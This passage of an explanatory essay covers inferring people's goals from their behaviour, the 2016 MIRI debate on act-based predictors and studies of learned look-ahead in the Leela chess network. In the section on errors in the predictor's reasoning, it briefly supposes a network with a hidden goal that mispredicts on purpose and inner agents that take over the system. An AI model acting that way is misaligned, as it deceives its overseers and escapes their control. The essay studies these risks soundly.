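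They tested it on twelve simulated agents in 14 × 14 grids with walls and seven squares that gave or took away points. One agent planned perfectly. Two were too easily tempted by immediate rewards, like someone who would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but takes the $100 on day 30. Another looked only a few steps ahead. One overestimated how reliably its moves would work, and one underestimated it. The other six were noisy versions of these.

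Shah and colleagues needed extra assumptions to get around the impossibility result. They first assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar environments, so they used one network for all the grids. This wasn't enough, because a planner that minimises a reversed reward can also plan the same way everywhere. They then tried two further assumptions separately. In one version, they gave the program the agent's rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 grids, and it learned the planner from those and used it to infer the rewards in the other 1,000. In the other, they gave it no rewards but assumed that the agent planned nearly perfectly, so they trained the network to imitate a perfect planner before adjusting it to fit the agent.

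To score an inferred reward, the researchers had a perfect planner pursue it and measured how much of the maximum true reward the planner earned. They also moved the walls and tested how often the learned planner and reward together predicted the agent's actions. The table shows both measures averaged over the twelve agents.

| Method | True reward earned | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% | 59% |
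| Assume the Boltzmann rule | 79.7% | 59% |
| Learn the planner from grids with known rewards | 89.5% | 60% |
| Learn planner and rewards in turn, starting from a perfect planner | 85.0% | 61% |
| Learn planner and rewards in turn, with no such start | −3.9% | 61% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% | 61% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% | 69% |

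When the program learned the planner and rewards in turn, it predicted 61% of actions whether or not it started from the perfect planner. But without that start, pursuing the inferred rewards earned less than zero. Learning the planner and rewards together without that start gave the best predictions but almost useless rewards, so an engineer who chose between these methods by predictive accuracy would have picked one of the worst for helping. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Shah said that pursuing a random reward in these grids would earn about zero on average, so the inferred rewards were arbitrary rather than consistently reversed.

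Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but Shah and colleagues concluded that the gain was small compared with the loss from using a neural network as a planner. When they replaced the network with an exact planner and the agent planned perfectly, the inferred rewards yielded 98.1% of the maximum. This agent was a favorable case for the exact planner, which reached only 8.7% with an agent that followed the Boltzmann rule. The exact planner averaged 71.9% over all twelve agents, less than both methods that started from a perfect planner.

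The study used no human data. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that people may have different biases in different tasks, which would undermine the assumption that the same planner fits every task.

### Evidence from outside the record

In the interview, Shah was fairly confident that learning a reward from human behaviour and then optimising it perfectly would not work on its own. He imagined that a system asked to design a city would read books on the subject, survey future residents and check its plans with the person who asked for them.

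Asking people what they want helps, though Christiano's table already contains their answers to every possible question. To use those answers, a program still has to assume that people mostly know what they want and mostly report it truthfully. This assumption is much weaker than assuming that people plan almost perfectly, and it rules out reversed goals. It helps less when people's words and actions conflict, as when a walker says they want exercise and then takes the bus.

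Mindermann and Armstrong call assumptions of this kind normative, because they specify which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. The hope is that a program could start with a small set and learn the rest from data. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) provides a framework for this. The modeller fixes the parts of the planner that define good decisions and learns other parts, such as how optimistic a person's beliefs are, from behaviour.

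A person's bias, if known, can even help a program infer their goal. In an example by Chan and colleagues, a rational person moves away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so a program can't tell from the move which reward they prefer. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference.

Looking at how someone reaches a decision could also help tell their goals from their mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, he has been betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Both explanations fit the call, but only the first involves working out the odds from the cards. If Alice were a computer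 program, a researcher could check which is right by reading the code, provided the variables are named accurately. With a human brain, the researcher would first have to work out what each signal represents.

### Good predictions from the wrong values

A model can be wrong about a person's values and still predict their actions well, as Steinhardt and Evans (2017) explain. In their example, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their actions correctly 99% of the time. A model with the right goal could be correct every time, but small errors about how the work leads to the goal may push its accuracy below 99%.

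Cross-entropy can favour the wrong explanation too. Suppose the program that assumes the person loves boring tasks gives the task a probability of 99% every day. Its loss is 1.0 over the first 99 days and 4.6 on the last, for a total of 5.6. If the other program has the right goal but underestimates the person's patience, and gives the correct action 94% every day, its total loss is 6.2. On day 101, the first program's mistake about the person's values will make it wrongly predict a return to the boring task, but this error comes after the period the engineer used to choose between the programs.

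Steinhardt and Evans accept that richer data might favour the right explanation, because someone working towards an exam studies differently from someone who likes studying. They also suggest giving more weight to the few predictions most closely tied to the goal, such as the prediction for day 100.

Another of their examples involves a systematic bias. Alice has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last day. By day six, a model that allows only random errors assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper, because someone who cared and planned well would have started at once. A model that also allows for her overvaluing the present never assigns this a high probability. The first model goes wrong because it leaves out procrastination as a possible explanation, and more idle days only strengthen its wrong conclusion.

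### How small an error is small enough

No model of human planning will be exactly right, so it matters whether using a nearly correct model leads us to infer a nearly correct goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that a nearly correct model often can't guarantee this. They measure the distance between two reward functions from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. They consider a distance of 0.5 very large, because the two rewards are then nearly unrelated.

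Skalse and Abate first show that, under the Boltzmann rule and similar models, two policies can be arbitrarily close and still come from almost opposite rewards. Suppose Mill Street is quicker by 0.01 minutes. At β = 1, the walker takes it 50.25% of the time. In a sample of 1,000 walks, they might take it only 495 times, and the program would infer that they slightly prefer Park Street. Acting on this would add about half a second to each trip, but the distance measure doesn't reflect the size of the loss because it first rescales every reward. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the measure is demanding and that other measures might allow weaker guarantees.

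The program may also assume the wrong discount rate, γ, which sets how much a reward loses value for each step of delay. However small this error is, the program can't guarantee a distance below 0.5.

A program that assumes the wrong discount rate can infer the wrong reward, because some rewards and penalties cancel out at one rate but not at another. Suppose a person's true rate is 0.99 and the program assumes 0.98. The program could add a reward of 980 points for entering the park and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving on the next step. At its assumed rate, the later penalty is worth −980, so the two cancel and the inferred reward fits the person's behaviour as well as before. At the true rate, the penalty is worth −990, so the two add up to −10 points for each visit to the park. Scaling up both amounts would produce a larger error. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about how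 actions change the situation.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) showed that an error in β does not affect which goal the program infers. If the program assumes a β twice the true value, it infers rewards half as large, which leaves the order of the person's preferences unchanged.

These results show what can go wrong but not how often. A program that can score routes only by minutes and busy crossings cannot add huge rewards for entering and leaving the park. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of the problems, as long as the restricted set still includes the true reward. That condition is plausible for a taxi driver's route but much less plausible for everything a person values.

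In all of their results, combining the inferred reward with the assumed planner still reproduces the observed behaviour exactly. They point out that someone who uses inverse reinforcement learning to imitate an expert doesn't need the inferred goal to be the true one, and their warning is mainly for people who need the true goal.

### When the ambiguity matters

A predictor often doesn't have to decide whether a choice reflects a goal or a mistake. If the Park Street walker might either like trees or have a false belief about Mill Street, the predictor can give each explanation half the weight and predict a 55% chance of Park Street after the sign goes up. The walker's choice will then shift the weights, and the earlier limit on a mixture's extra loss applies here too. Mindermann and Armstrong's result therefore doesn't refute the case for inferring goals in order to predict, although a program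 with few observations may rely on the wrong explanation in a new situation.

A program that is supposed to choose better than the person can't do so just by averaging over possible goals. If it gives equal weight to a goal and its reverse, every action has an expected value of zero, and no observation will shift the weights because both explanations predict the same behaviour. The program needs information about the goal from another source. In chess, the rules supply it by defining what counts as a win, so a program can add search to a cloned policy. In the Minecraft experiments, the blueprint supplied it. Nobody can write down a comparable rule for running a company or planning a life, so telling goals apart from mistakes becomes the main obstacle there.

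Cloning a policy avoids the obstacle only because the clone doesn't try to improve on the person.

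## Whether predicting a planner requires understanding planning

A network trained only to copy people's actions may still learn to plan, because people plan and the network has to match the results. In 2016, alignment researchers discussed whether engineers could trust such a network without a theory of how it plans, in the comments on Jessica Taylor's post *Notes from a Conversation on Act-Based and Goal-Directed Systems* (listed in MIRI, 2016).

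An act-based system does what it predicts its user would do or approve of, instead of pursuing a long-term goal of its own. A wrong prediction can therefore lead to a wrong action.

### Soares's argument and the first reply

In *Possibility of act-based agents*, Rice quotes one version of the claim that predicting a planner requires understanding planning. In this version, anything able to predict people who choose actions for their consequences must itself use "some kind of consequentialist machinery", for example by treating a person as an approximately rational agent. Taylor added in a post that engineers would probably have to understand this kind of reasoning before they could build the predictor.

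One commenter asked why predicting a planner should require understanding planning. Engineers expect to build predictors for many kinds of systems without first understanding each kind, so it isn't obvious why planners should be different.

Taylor answered by paraphrasing Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI. Engineers need to be able to explain why the predictor works. It probably works out what the person is trying to achieve and uses its own ability to plan towards the same goal, since physically simulating the person's brain would take far too much computation. To be confident in its predictions, engineers would then have to understand how it plans. The theory of good planning still has unsolved problems, including some in decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose), and the predictor may have to solve some of them too. Taylor wrote that she wasn't sure what to think of this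 argument. Later she said she was trying to put it in its strongest form and was not completely convinced by it.

The commenter replied that there are many possibilities between simulating a brain and running a planner. An approximate model of how someone thinks could predict most of their behaviour while leaving out nearly all the detail of their brain, and a network could learn such a model from data. A network can predict the weather without a built-in weather module, and by the same reasoning it doesn't need a hand-built planning module to predict planners. Rabinowitz and colleagues' ToMnet, built two years later without a planner, supports this reply on a small scale.

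Taylor had also asked Soares about a similar comparison with computer vision, where networks learn to recognise objects without anyone explaining how. Soares thought vision was easier because it doesn't need a long chain of thought, and because people do it with something similar to a neural network. He added that planning towards the wrong goal is much more dangerous than misidentifying an object. The commenter pointed out that people plan with neural networks too.

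### Choosing what to think about

Taylor then gave a different reason to expect planning inside a good predictor. People working on a hard question keep deciding which thought to pursue next. A program that predicts their answer has to make similar decisions, or it will waste computation on thoughts that don't help.

Taylor's example was a complicated maths question that a person has to break into parts. Long multiplication is a smaller example. To predict an adult's answer to 37 × 48, a program can add 37 × 8 = 296 and 37 × 40 = 1,480 to get 1,776. It doesn't have to split the problem the way the adult does, but unless it has memorised the answer, it has to find some useful way to split it. Taylor thought the point was clear for a person who thinks for two weeks but less clear for one who thinks for a minute, since pattern recognition might be enough to predict the second. She expected simple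 planning to be enough for a decent weather forecast, but not for predicting someone doing original research for more than an hour.

In the same discussion, Christiano mentioned a rule of thumb that a network can directly learn anything a person can do in a tenth of a second. Longer thinking involves choosing a strategy and deciding what to ignore, and he agreed that a system that predicts it will probably contain something that plans. Asking for "just" a predictor of people therefore doesn't make the problem simpler. Planning that appears during training will also be harder to understand than planning that was designed.

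He disagreed with his MIRI colleagues about what researchers should do next. They wanted to work out the theory of good decisions first, so that an AI system would start with the right theory. He thought an act-based system could start with a wrong theory and let people correct it, and that researchers should first solve the problems with the learning methods they already had.

One of Taylor's premises is now out of date. She wrote that ordinary neural networks couldn't decide what to think about, although neural Turing machines, which can read from and write to a separate memory, perhaps could. Language models now often write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they choose how to break up a question. They learned to do this from text and further training, without their developers needing a finished theory of planning.

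By the end of the exchange, Taylor and the commenter agreed that a network could learn to plan without anyone understanding how. The commenter noted that Taylor's point about choosing thoughts applied to predicting anything difficult, not just people, and doubted that it called for a deep theory of decision-making. Taylor restated the controversial claim as a claim about safety, saying that engineers need to understand planning to train safe predictors of people making plans.

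### A good plan for the wrong goal

The commenter asked whether a safe predictor was any different from an accurate one. Taylor answered that a very accurate predictor would be safe, but a partly accurate one might not be. A program could be very good at planning but mediocre at working out people's goals. It would predict well in training but later occasionally output a plan well designed for the wrong objective.

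Suppose a town's traffic manager plans diversions for walkers whenever there is a street fair. She wants walks to be short and the ambulance route to stay clear, so she deducts 1 point from a plan for each minute of the average walk and 20 points if it blocks the ambulance route. A program has records of 200 small fairs, none of them near the hospital, and infers that she only cares about the length of walks. The inferred goal and her real one lead to the same plans for all these fairs, so the mistake doesn't lower the program's score for predicting her plans.

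Then the town holds a large festival, and the program has to predict her plan and put up the signs.

| Diversion | Average walk | Ambulance route | Score by her goal | Score by the inferred goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital Road | 10 minutes | Blocked | −30 | −10 |
| Park Street | 14 minutes | Clear | −14 | −14 |

The manager would almost certainly choose Park Street, but the program, using the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, gives Hospital Road a probability of 98%. The program's signs are consistent and walkers get home quickly, so nobody may notice the error until an ambulance is late. Better planning would make things worse here, because a program that considers more diversions may find a faster one through the ambulance bay, and its score does not penalize that route.

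A policy cloned from the same 200 fairs would probably fail differently. It may have learned to close the street where the fair is held and send people to the next street. If the festival fills six neighbouring streets, the policy would then send walkers from one closed street into another, and anyone who read the plan could see that it was useless.

The contrast is only a tendency. A clone that has learned to pick the shortest diversion will also send people down Hospital Road, and a program with the wrong goal and a poor planner will produce plans as useless as the clone's. The danger Taylor describes arises when a program plans well but knows too little about the goal, and someone acts on its prediction. If the program only forecasts where the manager will put the signs, she will still put them on Park Street, and the only result is a wrong forecast.

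Better records would fix this example without any theory of planning. Suppose the records included one fair near the hospital with the same two choices. Her choice of Park Street would have a probability close to 100% under the real goal and 1.8% under the inferred goal, so that one observation would multiply the odds in favour of the real goal by about 56. However, the program's candidate goals have to include the real one, and the engineer has to know which kind of fair is missing from the records. Both conditions are harder to meet when the plan is for a company instead of a street fair, because a choice could reflect either the planner's goal or a mistake.

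Christiano was more optimistic about act-based systems because even a vague understanding of people is enough to know that they wouldn't do or approve of something catastrophic. A predictor would have to be badly wrong about them to suggest it. Christiano said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, objected that a predictor might generalise wrongly from many ordinary decisions. It might learn that people do whatever maximises some measure of utility, and then apply that measure where it no longer matches what they want. The program in the example makes this mistake, using minutes as its measure. Knowing that traffic managers don't block ambulances would stop it from blocking one only if it also checked whether its plan would do so.

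### Errors in the predictor's own reasoning

Taylor also worried that a predictor might have the right goal but the wrong decision theory. A program may need to get decision theory right to predict what someone will write in a paper on the subject, and it can't if none of the models it considers contains the right theory.

One reply was that for every model with a poor decision theory, there is a similar model with a better one. Once the records include a case where the two predict differently, training will favour the better model. This works best if training can correct one feature at a time. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million possible models, but only 20 single corrections to try from any one of them. Another reply was that a mistaken decision theory is a mild problem, and that a design which can't cope with it certainly can't handle a system that errs on purpose.

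Taylor gave an extreme example of that last kind. The network might contain something with a goal of its own that decides which predictions to output. It would predict correctly most of the time and incorrectly whenever that served its goal. Rice describes a similar doubt about act-based systems. If the best way to predict an overseer creates goal-directed agents inside the system, they might eventually take control of it. This kind of failure requires much more than the ambulance failure, which was an ordinary error about what someone wanted. Training would also have to produce a goal other than predicting well, and the exchange offered no evidence that it would.

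### Look-ahead inside a chess network

In 2016, nobody could check whether a network like this had learned to plan, but researchers have since looked for planning inside trained networks. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that suggests moves to the chess engine Leela. They ran it without the engine's tree search, so it chose each move in a single pass through its 15 layers. It still reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess.

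They used chess puzzles that have one winning move, followed by a known best line of play. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network could not. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the third move in a line is the first player's second turn.

Leela keeps separate internal signals for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece. They chose the change to affect Leela's answer much more than the weaker network's. They then copied the signals for a single square from the changed position into Leela's calculation for the original one. If the correct move became much less likely, that square's original signals had carried information Leela needed.

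The square where the third move would land was unusually important, even though that move was still two turns away. Replacing that square's signals in one of the middle layers lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the one that had been changed and the one where the first move lands, replacing the signals of the most sensitive square in each puzzle lowered the log-odds by only 0.55, which would take 50% to about 37%.

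Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. They set the strength of this connection to zero, changing just one of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log-odds of the right move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18%. Other parts of the network follow how particular pieces move. When a knight made the third move, for example, they stopped the knight parts from passing on information from the square where the knight would land. Blocking the parts that matched the piece lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles in this test, while blocking parts for other pieces had little effect.

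Finally, the researchers trained a simple program to read the landing square of the third move from Leela's internal signals. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when the signals came from an untrained copy of the network.

These results show that the network uses information about future moves in some positions, but not how often it does so in ordinary games, because Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where looking ahead was likely to matter. The effects were also weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares several. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reports evidence that it does consider alternatives, and that it can process information about positions up to seven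 moves ahead. How far ahead it looks varies a lot with the position.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) cites work by Bush and colleagues (2025) that identified planning outside chess, in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes into place. Jenner and colleagues, citing Hubinger and colleagues (2019), point out that learned optimisation of this general kind could bring new risks. They suggest that networks like Leela could be used to study these risks safely.

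### When the network finds the move and rejects it

Knowing that a network looks ahead isn't enough to predict what it will do. Sandmann and colleagues checked which move the same Leela network would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different one. The network solved 23,601 other puzzles that met the same difficulty criteria.

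The network still looked ahead on the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on them, they found similar signs of future moves, with somewhat smaller effects. Leela's second output, which estimates who will win, also rated the position after the winning move above the position after the network's chosen move in 97% of these puzzles.

Of the winning moves, 87% were part of a line that gave up a piece, and the network usually chose quieter moves instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play, which is sensible in most positions but wrong in these. They tested this by adjusting its internal signals to counter that preference, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

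This is nearly the reverse of the failure Taylor described. The network had computed a good plan for the right goal, but a learned habit overrode it. In a model of people, this mixture of planning and habit could be accurate, because human players also see a sacrifice and decide it looks too risky.

Sandmann and colleagues found a systematic error and largely reversed it, although nobody has a full description of how Leela looks ahead. This favours the commenter's view of how much theory engineers need. But they could recognise the error because every puzzle had a known solution, whereas the records of the traffic manager's 200 fairs don't show what she would do near the hospital.

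### From predicting a search to predicting a person

Although Leela is meant to win games, its network was trained to predict how often tree search tried each move in games played by an earlier version. Tree search is a form of planning, and the network learned some look-ahead by copying its choices. This is good evidence that training a network to predict a planner can produce planning, even if no one designs the network to plan.

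The planner in this case was a program trying to win. A good plan for winning is also a good prediction of what the search will choose, so the network did not have to learn how people make mistakes. Doing a task is also different from predicting how a person will do it. A program that multiplies 37 by 48 only has to reach 1,776, but one that predicts the answers of a class of ten-year-olds also has to expect some of them to leave the zero off 1,480, add 148 to 296 and write 444. Similarly, an AI agent can finish a week's research by a route no scientist would take, which tells us little about whether it could predict which dead ends a particular scientist will try. In the first Maia tests, Leela played far better chess than the Maia networks but predicted people's moves less well.

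Networks trained on human games are closer to the question of 2016. Their scores suggest that they haven't learned all the planning that the human players do. In *Matilda*, Stockfish's evaluations clearly improved Maia-3's predictions for the highest-rated players. If Maia-3 had learned to look ahead as well as these players do, Stockfish's evaluations would have helped much less.

Researchers could look inside Maia-3 with the methods Jenner and colleagues used on Leela. The most useful positions would be traps, where many players make a tempting move because they expect a reply that a good opponent won't give. If Maia-3 has learned to model the player's plan, it should internally represent the reply the player is hoping for. If it instead plans like an engine and then adjusts for human error, it should represent the reply that punishes the mistake. If researchers found neither, the network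 might be recognising the kind of position in which people fall for traps, without looking ahead.
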